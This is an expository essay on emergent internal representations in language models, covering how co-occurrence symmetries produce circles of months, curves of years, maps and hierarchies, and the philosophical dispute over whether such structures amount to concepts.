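# Emergent representations in language models and the problem of saying which concepts they hold

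## What text-only models learn, and what is usually meant by a concept

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. During training, the network develops internal structure that nobody specified. For example, researchers have found that models encode the names of the months in a circle. Such structures are called emergent representations. Some philosophers and computer scientists take them as evidence that a model has concepts, roughly as a person has the concept of a month or of the colour red. Others hold that a system that has only ever processed text cannot have concepts, however orderly its internal structure is.

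The dispute is clearest for text-only models, whose training data include no images, sound or bodily interaction. Developers now train many flagship models on images as well, and if such a model encodes colours in a sensible order, it is hard to say how much of that order came from the images.

### From text to lists of numbers

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages break into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German sentence of twelve words.

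Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. During training the real text supplies the right answer, and the algorithm computes a penalty, called the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that had put all its probability on the right token would incur no loss. Over a text of *N* tokens, training lowers the average:

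*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *P*(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After each batch of text, the algorithm shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

A network that has learned something about flowers, arithmetic or novelists will predict better, so training favours such learning even though none of these subjects appears in the formula. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentences that lack their last word. A model can complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" more reliably if it has registered that all three are flowers. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires a little mathematics, and completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about Virginia Woolf. Their last example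 is "The professor said that", followed by "he". From enough sentences like that one, a model picks up a gender bias by the same process through which it learned about flowers.

Inside the network, each token is a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. This vector is called the token's representation, though whether it represents anything in the stricter philosophical sense is part of the dispute. A given token, such as "it", starts with the same vector in every text, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. At each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention can bring information from "class" into the vector for "it". According to earlier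 work reviewed in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), lower layers tend to encode surface features of the text and higher layers more abstract meaning. The network computes its prediction from the top layer's output vectors.

Researchers study these vectors mainly with two tools. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a given fact from the vectors, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An intervention changes the vectors to test whether the output changes as predicted. Both are necessary because a probe can find information that the model does not use. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from the vectors of BERT, a text-only model, and BERT became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had been using that information.

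### What "emergent" means

Here, a property of a representation is emergent if no label, objective or design choice specified it, even if someone can explain it afterwards. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) records a similar usage, in which the word covers everything that develops implicitly while a model trains on next-token prediction.

The better-known usage of "emergent" refers to sudden jumps in ability as models get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large ones have. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, repeat a much-cited example in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

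Some of these jumps come from the scoring. Rylan Schaeffer, who led the best-known critique, pointed out to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that a test requiring an exact match gives a sum that is off by one digit the same score as a wild guess. Small models can therefore improve for a long time without any change in their score. But scoring does not explain everything. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed small text-only models from the Pythia family through training, at five sizes and from ten random starting points each. It tracked a smooth measure, the probability of the correct token, which still rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The timing of the jump varied between starting points. It came earlier on average in larger models, and never came in some of the smallest. The jump coincided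 with the appearance of particular attention patterns, and copying those patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump recovered most of the missing ability.

Abrupt learning does occur, at least for some tasks, but it is separate from emergence in representations. A small model could gradually learn to represent the months as a circle, and the circle would still be emergent because nobody specified it. The two uses of "emergence" overlap in this respect, since Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* lists not being explicitly specified by the trainer as a notable feature of emergent abilities.

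A more serious objection is that "emergent" may just mean "learned". Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, give the example of ChatGPT producing plausible chess moves, which should not be surprising because the Web is full of chess transcripts. They argue that if a property counts as emergent merely because the developers did not know the data contained it, then training is a very expensive way to find out what is on the Web. If it counts only when the data contained nothing relevant, they know of no evidence that any such property exists, and of no adequate method for checking. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, reach a related conclusion. In physics, elaborate patterns can arise from many simple parts following simple rules. A language model gets its structure from an environment that is already elaborate, and the more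 that language already contains about the world, the weaker the case for calling the result emergent. They would reserve the word for cases where the network has formed a new, coarser description and works with that, much as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water from pressure and mass without tracking molecules.

The objection seems right but incomplete, and the definition above allows for it. The circle of months surely exists because of how people write about months. But a text is a string of tokens with no circle in it, so the form the regularity takes inside the network still needs explaining. The network also does more than store old sentences. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they demonstrably produce text found nowhere in their training data. And learning something from data can hardly count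 against having a concept of it, since children have to learn the months too.

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot reason or use concepts because it only predicts the next token. They argue that this inference overlooks the later stages of training, in which developers use examples of good responses and human rankings of the model's answers to optimise it for more than continuing web pages. They also argue that it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

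Grzankowski, Downes and Forber make the argument at greater length in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). They respond to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who grants that next-token prediction is enough to solve new reasoning problems but insists that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". They reply that anyone that strict should say the model only multiplies numbers. People say instead that it predicts tokens because developers optimised the multiplication for that. By the same reasoning, if developers then optimise the model to answer questions, it is a question-answerer. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started adding colours and moulds for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that purpose.

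The Play-Doh argument depends on the later stages of training, so it doesn't cover the many experiments on representations that use base models, which have had only the next-token stage. For those models the better argument is about explanation, and Grzankowski and colleagues make one of these too. Suppose one model is good on baseball history and another is good on baking. Both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s and is very bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to mention what each network has learned about how words and sentences fit together. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just prediction" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which they say explained how organisms get assembled but not how the assembled parts work together.

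None of this shows that any model has concepts, only that we can't dismiss the possibility without further argument. Facts about how a model is built can still rule out some capacities, and Millière and Buckner mention mathematical proofs that limit what networks of this design can compute. But where no such proof applies, researchers have to examine the trained network.

### What people expect of someone who has a concept

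To look for a concept in a model, we need to know what having that concept involves. People expect several things of someone who has the concept RED (the capitals mark the concept, as opposed to the word or the colour). She can sort red things, such as tomatoes and fire engines, from things that are not red, such as limes. She can infer that whatever is scarlet is red, that whatever is red is coloured, and that nothing red all over is also green all over. Her thoughts about red refer to a colour that things in the world have, so she can be wrong, as when a red lamp makes a white wall look red. She can combine the concept with others and think of a red piano without having come across one. She can also recognise red by sight in decent light.

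These are different abilities, and having one does not guarantee having the others. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that English speakers sort the sounds /r/ and /l/ into sharp categories when they listen, yet need have no concept of either sound that they could use in deliberate thought. Many theorists therefore also require that concepts can be freely recombined. Under the generality constraint, proposed by the philosopher Gareth Evans in 1982, someone who can think that the car is red and that the door is old must also be able to think that the door is red. A person may also refer to something without sorting it correctly. A man who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles will apply the concept to the wrong cases, but on most current philosophical theories his thoughts are still about arthritis. Researchers disagree about how much recognition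 by the senses matters, and psychologists have several competing theories of what information people store with a concept.

These differences rarely matter in everyday life, because people usually have all of the abilities together. Someone who reasons well about red things can nearly always pick them out and talk about them too, so ordinary speech has never had to settle which of the abilities determines whether someone has the concept. People blind from birth are an exception, since they talk sensibly about colours they have never seen. A text-only model is a far more extreme case. It can produce the inference from scarlet to coloured, and it can sort tomatoes from limes when they are presented as words, but it cannot recognise anything by sight. Philosophers disagree about whether its word "red" refers to the colour.

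### Two questions and four views

One question is why training produces an orderly arrangement of months and colours when the loss function has no term for either. The other is whether such structure amounts to having concepts, and whether a model that contains it therefore knows anything.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute between Yildirim and Paul, who credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, and critics who answer that models "don't know anything" in the human sense. Freire and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence for structured internal representations, but deny that this settles the dispute. They say that the model may not use the information a probe finds, and that it acquired this information by predicting text, not by acting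 in the world, taking part in social life or trying to find out what is true. Interventions can show whether the model uses the information. No experiment on a text-only model will resolve the objection about where the information came from, because that is a disagreement about what concepts and knowledge require.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions, partly by whether they credit a model with inferences alone or also with reference. Most of the argument about concepts is between four views. On the first, a concept requires contact with the things it is about, and a model that has met only text has symbols connected only to other symbols. On the second, a concept is defined by its relations to other concepts, which text records in great detail. On the third, a concept is an internal state that carries information about something and that the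 system uses for that reason. On the fourth, the ordinary notion of a concept combines abilities that a system can have separately, and it would be better to divide or replace the notion than to keep asking whether models have concepts.

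## How regularities in text become shapes in the representations

Language models encode the months in a circle because of how often people mention each pair of months close together. January appears near February and December more often than near July, and such frequencies are enough to determine the shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved this for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Word embeddings are simpler than language models. They give each word one fixed vector, learned only from counts of which words appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues also found the same shapes in a large language model, but they have no proof for that case.

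### From counts to vectors

The counts came from English Wikipedia: 3.37 million articles, about 2.7 billion words, and a vocabulary of the 25,000 most frequent words. Two words co-occur if they stand within 16 words of each other, and closer pairs count for more. Frequent words co-occur with almost everything, so the raw counts mean little. Karkada and colleagues therefore compared *P*ᵢⱼ, the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, with *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ, which is what that probability would be if writers scattered their words at random. The normalised co-occurrence is

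*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

A pair that appears together exactly as often as chance predicts scores 0. A pair that appears three times as often scores (3 − 1)/2, or 1. Scores stay between −2 and 2. Unless a pair appears far more or less often than chance predicts, *M*ᵢⱼ is close to log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ). For the pair that appears three times as often, that logarithm is 1.10.

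Word2vec, the best-known word-embedding program, goes through a text and pulls together the vectors of words that co-occur and pushes apart those of words that don't. In earlier work with James Simon and Michael DeWeese, Karkada and Yasaman Bahri showed that this comes close to solving a simpler problem, finding vectors whose inner products match the table *M* as well as possible. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is large when the vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. With 25,000 words and perhaps 1,000 coordinates per word, the match can't be perfect, and the best the program can do is keep the table's largest eigenmodes.

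An eigenmode is a pattern that gives every word a number, and that the table hands back unchanged except for its size. Replace each word's number with the sum of all the words' numbers, each weighted by *M*, and the result is the old pattern times a constant:

Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ φ(*j*) = λ φ(*i*)

The constant λ is the eigenvalue, and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the table. Each eigenmode φ, scaled to length 1, gives one coordinate of the embedding, which for word *i* is √λ φ(*i*).

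### Four seasons on a circle

A vocabulary of four words is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the counts give this table:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each entry depends only on how far apart the two seasons are. The table has four eigenmodes:

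- The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 for every season, so its eigenvalue is 0.8.
- The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), winter against summer, gives 1 + 0.6 for winter and 0.2 − 0.2 for spring. Its eigenvalue is 1.6.
- The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), spring against autumn, also has eigenvalue 1.6.
- The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.2, so its eigenvalue is 0 and it contributes nothing.

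The constant pattern gives all four seasons the same coordinate, about 0.45. Researchers usually remove it by centring, which means subtracting the average vector from each word's vector. That leaves two coordinates, with winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). The seasons therefore lie in calendar order on a circle of radius √0.8, or about 0.89.

The inner product is 0.8 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −0.8 for opposite seasons. The constant coordinate adds 0.45², or about 0.2, to each, giving 1, 0.2 and −0.6, matching the original table.

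The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words. Put each month at a position *x* around the year, and let *M* depend only on the separation *a* between two months, through some function *C*(*a*). Now try the pattern cos(*kx*), with *k* chosen so that a whole number of waves fits into the year. For the month at *x*, the weighted sum is

Σ *C*(*a*) cos(*k*(*x* + *a*)) = cos(*kx*) Σ *C*(*a*) cos(*ka*) − sin(*kx*) Σ *C*(*a*) sin(*ka*)

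The last sum is zero because *C* is the same forwards and backwards in time, while the sine changes sign. This leaves the original cosine times a constant, so the cosine is an eigenmode. The sine is also an eigenmode with the same eigenvalue, so the embedding stretches both patterns equally, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

The same result can be seen without algebra. Shifting every month forward by one place leaves the table of counts unchanged, a property called translation symmetry. The arrangement of the vectors must therefore also look the same after the shift, as it does when the shift is a rotation by a twelfth of a turn.

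In Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. Karkada and colleagues calculated that, in this case, the wave that completes *n* cycles a year has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²*n*²)), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The once-a-year wave is therefore the largest, and the first two coordinates show a circle. A third coordinate adds the twice-a-year wave and bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers call a Pringle.

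Real months fit the theory well but not perfectly. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the calculation on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The theory predicts equal eigenvalues within each pair, but they found 2.17 and 1.59 for the once-a-year pair, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the twice-a-year pair. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees, compared with an ideal of 30.

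Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a text-only language model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the vector at the last token. These vectors also lay on a circle in calendar order. Other researchers report similar loops for the days of the week and, in language models trained on text, for the hues of the colour wheel.

### Years on an open curve

The vectors for years have to lie along a curve, even though years don't wrap around, because distant years are all about equally dissimilar. Co-occurrence between years drops quickly over the first few decades of separation and then levels off, so 1700 is nearly as unrelated to 1900 as it is to 2020. A straight line centred at zero doesn't fit this pattern, because the inner product of the first and last years would be as strongly negative as that of the first year with itself is positive.

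Karkada and colleagues solved this case exactly as well. The eigenmodes are still sines and cosines, but the ends of the line alter their wavelengths, so that the number of waves fitting into the period is no longer whole. The first coordinate climbs through the middle of the period. The second is high in the middle and low towards both ends. Plotted together they form an open loop, like a horseshoe, and the faster, smaller waves add ripples to it. Mathematicians call such a curve, or a surface of the same kind, a manifold. (Whether a whole manifold or each point on it should count as one concept is a separate question.)

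The Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. So many articles deal with the war years that distance in time is no longer the only thing affecting how similar the embeddings are. Gemma 2's vectors deviate for a different reason. The model's tokenizer splits years into single digits, so years with similar spellings, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, get similar vectors.

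### Deleting the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the program learns the circle simply from writers listing the months in order or mentioning neighbouring months in the same sentence. They removed that evidence by setting every month-month entry in the Wikipedia table to 0, as if months co-occurred with each other exactly at chance. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for the 25,000 words.

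The months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products between them came close to the co-occurrence values that the researchers had deleted.

The explanation is that the months are not the only seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. The time of year is a latent variable, an unseen quantity that influences which words appear. Karkada and colleagues model it by giving each word *i* a favourite time of year *t*ᵢ, and letting its probability rise and fall around that time:

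*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) [1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)]

Here *g* peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives *P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ [1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)], where the function *K* depends only on the time between the two words' peaks. So the translation symmetry that the earlier proofs assume follows from the existence of seasons.

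The example of the four seasons shows why the deletion has so little effect. If the vocabulary contained only the four names, deleting their co-occurrences would set the whole table to 0. Suppose instead that each season has 100 words with the same row in the table, such as "winter", "ski", "snow" and 97 others. The patterns stay the same, but each sum runs over 100 times as many words, so the two circular eigenvalues rise from 1.6 to 160. Deleting the entries between the four names now changes only 16 of the table's 160,000 entries. The circular eigenvalues hardly change, and the radius of the names' circle shrinks from 0.894 to 0.886. "Winter" stays almost in place because it still co-occurs with "ski" and "snow" at the usual rates.

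The deletion adds eigenmodes whose eigenvalues are at most about 1.6 in magnitude. An embedding with a limited number of dimensions drops these modes, but one with as many dimensions as words would have room for them, and the deletion would show. The general proof similarly relies on the important eigenvalues growing in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects the same 144 entries.

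Karkada and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They used only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with no month-month co-occurrences, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order, as expected if seasonality produces the circle.

I think this is the most informative experiment in the paper, because it shows that a word's place among the months depends on much more than its appearing near the names of other months. But the experiment altered a table of counts and did not retrain a language model on edited text.

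### Maps and timelines

Before there was a theory of how these shapes arise, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They ran newspaper headlines and the names of places, people and works through the models, and recorded the vector at the last token of each. They then trained linear probes to predict each item's location or date from its vector, and tested the probes on items not used in training. The results below are for the smallest and largest models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. *R*² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

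| Items | Number | Quantity predicted | *R*², 7B | *R*², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
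| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned linear representations of space and time, which they described as basic ingredients of a world model.

The theory explains how a linear probe can succeed even though the vectors lie on a curve. The probe has to recover a steadily rising quantity, such as the year, from coordinates that rise and fall like sine waves. A weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a steady slope, and adding faster waves improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues proved that with *r* coordinates the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*r* for points on a line and 1/√*r* for points on a map. For many evenly spaced words on a line, their bound works out to about 1.2/(*r* − 1) of the variance, so 21 coordinates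 leave at most about 6% unexplained.

Maps work the same way in two dimensions. If the names of two US states co-occur more often the closer the states are, the largest eigenmodes vary slowly across the country. Karkada and colleagues found this pattern for the 48 contiguous states in both word embeddings and Gemma 2. For Gemma 2, they had to set aside the largest mode, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

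It is less clear how detailed the maps are. Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a model might encode only which country each place is in. A probe trained on true coordinates could then learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre, producing a map whose geography came from the probe. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing scores 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not at the right spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as weak evidence that the model itself encodes the geometry.

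Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives reason to be more cautious. He ran the same probes on static word embeddings, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. These averages reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, with no network processing the name. Llama-2 7B did much better, at about 0.88 and 0.78, but most of its advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an *R*² of 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the static embeddings.

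Part of the difference arises because an average over words does not distinguish one Springfield from another. When Barenholtz used static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, the scores rose to 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death, with the score for years of death about the same as Llama-2's. He notes that these vectors have an unfair advantage, since each is already tied to a specific place or person and the test data also comes from Wikipedia.

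This fits the theory fairly well. If the largest eigenmodes vary slowly, coarse position should be easy to read and fine position hard. But Llama-2 also holds some finer geography. Barenholtz removed everything from its vectors that a country label could predict, and trained a new probe on the remainder. That probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. So I think the original probes found more than a list of countries but less than a map of the world.

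All these probes are trained on the correct answers, so the probes themselves may have supplied the geometry. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) projected the output vectors of embedding models without a trained probe and still recovered meaningful chronological and spatial order.

### Chords, stars and family trees

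Circles and maps come from one kind of symmetry, in which the co-occurrence counts stay the same when every word shifts by the same amount. Storan and colleagues generalised this result in October 2026. They proved that if any mathematical group of operations rearranges a set of words without changing the co-occurrence table, the coordinates of the embedding are the group's irreducible representations, which are its elementary building blocks. For a cycle like the year, these are sines and cosines.

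The first new case is the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords, with one of each kind for each of the twelve notes. Transposing a chord moves all its notes by the same interval, and inverting it turns the intervals upside down, which swaps major and minor. In 371 chorales by Bach, these operations leave the table of which chords appear near each other nearly unchanged. A version of the table that obeys the symmetry exactly has only 19 free numbers but accounts for 82% of the variation. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles of equal radius, one of major chords and one of minor chords. In the largest pair of coordinates, the chords follow the circle of fifths, the order in which C is next to G and G is next to D. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels. ChordBERT,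 a small transformer trained on sequences of chords, also had the two circles, with a similarity of 0.91.

In the second case, Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich found that language models asked about closeness in the sky arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. The simplest three reproduce the sphere, and in theory finer ones should follow in blocks of five, then seven. Storan and colleagues later found blocks in roughly this order in five of seven models, including Mistral Large 2, a text-only model with 123 billion parameters.

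The evidence that the star sphere comes from text is weaker. A general Wikipedia sample showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, so Storan and colleagues examined 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the relation was statistically significant. In those four, the average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 in Mistral Large 2. Selecting books this way made the sphere easier to find, so the result shows that some texts contain the pattern, but not that most writing about stars does. They estimate from simulations that about 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would be enough to match the model, which may well have been trained on that much.

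Categories within categories have yet another structure. Karkada and colleagues listed hierarchies among the things their theory did not explain, but Nava and Wyart (2026) have since extended the theory to hierarchies in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They start from WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words co-occur less often the farther apart they are on this tree, and the decline is again roughly exponential.

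For the words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", suppose *M* is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two different animals or two different plants, and 0.1 for an animal and a plant. After the constant mode, the largest eigenmode, with eigenvalue 1.3, separates the animals from the plants. Two smaller ones, each with eigenvalue 0.5, separate bird from fish and flower from tree. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, holds for regular trees in general. They also found it in word embeddings built from many parts of WordNet, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, an earlier text-only model, uses to score possible next tokens. Attributes with two values, such as singular and plural, give single directions instead of curves or trees.

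### Context, training and use

All of these proofs concern word embeddings or idealised tables of counts. No one has proved that training a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, produces the same shapes. The evidence for large language models is that predictions made for the simpler systems keep turning out roughly right for them too.

Even for word embeddings, the mathematics is simplified. The main proofs assume that *M* has no negative eigenvalues, but when *M* is computed from Wikipedia, about half are negative. As a result, the formulas get the relative sizes of the waves about right but usually miss their absolute size. Storan and colleagues also warn that many families of words will have no such symmetry. Months, chords and stars are favourable cases, and the theory explains much less about words like "promise" or "furniture".

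The theory's clearest gap is that it doesn't account for context. A word embedding has one vector for both the month "May" and the verb "may", and this vector lies off the circle. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when they computed the circle's axes. Storan and colleagues instead filtered the text, keeping "may" only next to a number or another month. This retained 3,129 of 19,115 occurrences and raised the average match with the theory from 0.90 to 0.96. A language model can use context to separate the two meanings. When Gemma 2 is given the bare word "May", its vector stays off the circle through all the layers. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades as the vector passes through the network, but the theory doesn't explain how this happens.

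In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured, for each pair of tokens, how much one attends to the other on average at every layer over a large body of text. They used these averages and the model's own parameters to predict the average vector of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer. In GPT-2, a text-only model, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual averages stayed above 0.9 through the middle layers. Replacing average attention with plain co-occurrence made the predictions worse, though still better than those from the other substitutes. Co-occurrence therefore seems to be a good first approximation to what a trained model does on average, but the model has learned something beyond it.

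Adler and colleagues replaced the attention in three text-only Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) with its average. Early in training, this made no difference to the loss on real text. Later, the original models had a lower loss, starting around the time they learned to continue patterns that appear earlier in the same text. This makes it plausible that simple counts shape the representations first and that the handling of context builds on them, which would explain why a theory without context predicts so much.

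The theory also implies that a model can arrange the months in a circle even if the circle doesn't help it count months, since the circle appears in word embeddings without any such task. Nava and Wyart similarly say that hierarchies may be useful but did not arise because of their usefulness. The shape alone is therefore not evidence that a model uses it, but for time there is also evidence from interventions. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activity of a single neuron in Llama-2 7B at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out. Joshua Engels and colleagues provided evidence from interventions that language models use their circles of days and months, which suit questions such as which month comes five months after November.

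## How training produces reusable directions and general rules

Word embeddings often represent an attribute with the same direction across different words. In the classic example, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Many attributes show no such pattern. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GloVe embeddings solved 75% of one set of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") but fewer than 30% of a larger set.

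Language models have a reason to reuse directions, which lies in how they turn vectors into probabilities. A model has an output vector *g*(*y*) for every token *y*. The probability of *y* after a text *x* is proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)), where *f*(*x*) is the vector from the last layer. For any two tokens, such as "he" and "she", this gives

log [*P*(he | *x*) / *P*(she | *x*)] = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(he) − *g*(she))

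Suppose that changing "king" to "queen" in a sentence lowers the odds of "he" against "she" a hundredfold, that changing "man" to "woman" does the same, and that the two changes also have the same effect on the odds between any other two tokens. The two shifts in *f* then have the same inner product with every difference between output vectors. If those differences span the space, the two shifts are equal. With real words, the effects match only partly, since "queen" also makes "bee" more likely and "woman" does not.

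Lee and colleagues point out that the published proofs of this kind cover only the last layer. In experiments, however, linear structure also appears in earlier layers, and for sentiment it is clearest in the middle layers.

### A score for shared directions

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) measure how closely an attribute's direction in one context matches its direction in another. Their example uses shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They average the network's vectors for each of the four combinations. Subtracting the average for red circles from the average for red squares gives the direction of shape among red things, and the same subtraction with the blue averages gives its direction among blue things. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they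 are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Probe users can use the score to estimate how well a probe will work on examples unlike those it was trained on. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red examples, and the averages for blue squares and blue circles lie four standard deviations apart. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, the probe gets about 2% of blue examples wrong if α is 1, 16% if α is 0.5, and half of them if α is 0.

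An interaction between the attributes lowers the score. Each average vector is a constant, plus or minus a shape part *S*, plus or minus a colour part, plus or minus an interaction part *I* whose sign is the product of the other two signs. The direction of shape is then 2(*S* + *I*) among red things and 2(*S* − *I*) among blue things. If *S* and *I* are at right angles, the cosine between these two directions is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the squared length of *I* divided by that of *S*. Yang and colleagues treat ν as a noise-to-signal ratio.

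They then ask what α becomes when a network has finished training. Both the inputs and the targets, which are the outputs the network learns to produce, have a noise-to-signal ratio of their own. The answer is

α = (1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*), where *s* = √(input ratio × target ratio)

If the ratios are 0.25 for the inputs and 0.04 for the targets, *s* is √0.01, or 0.1, and α is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. This α lies between the inputs' own score of 0.60 and the targets' 0.92. If the targets have no noise, *s* is 0 and α is 1, however noisy the inputs are.

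Each pattern, whether shape or interaction, grows at a rate that depends on the product of its strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. Growth slows as the pattern gets large, so in the long run its learned strength is proportional to the square root of that product. Dividing the interaction's learned strength by the shape's gives *s*.

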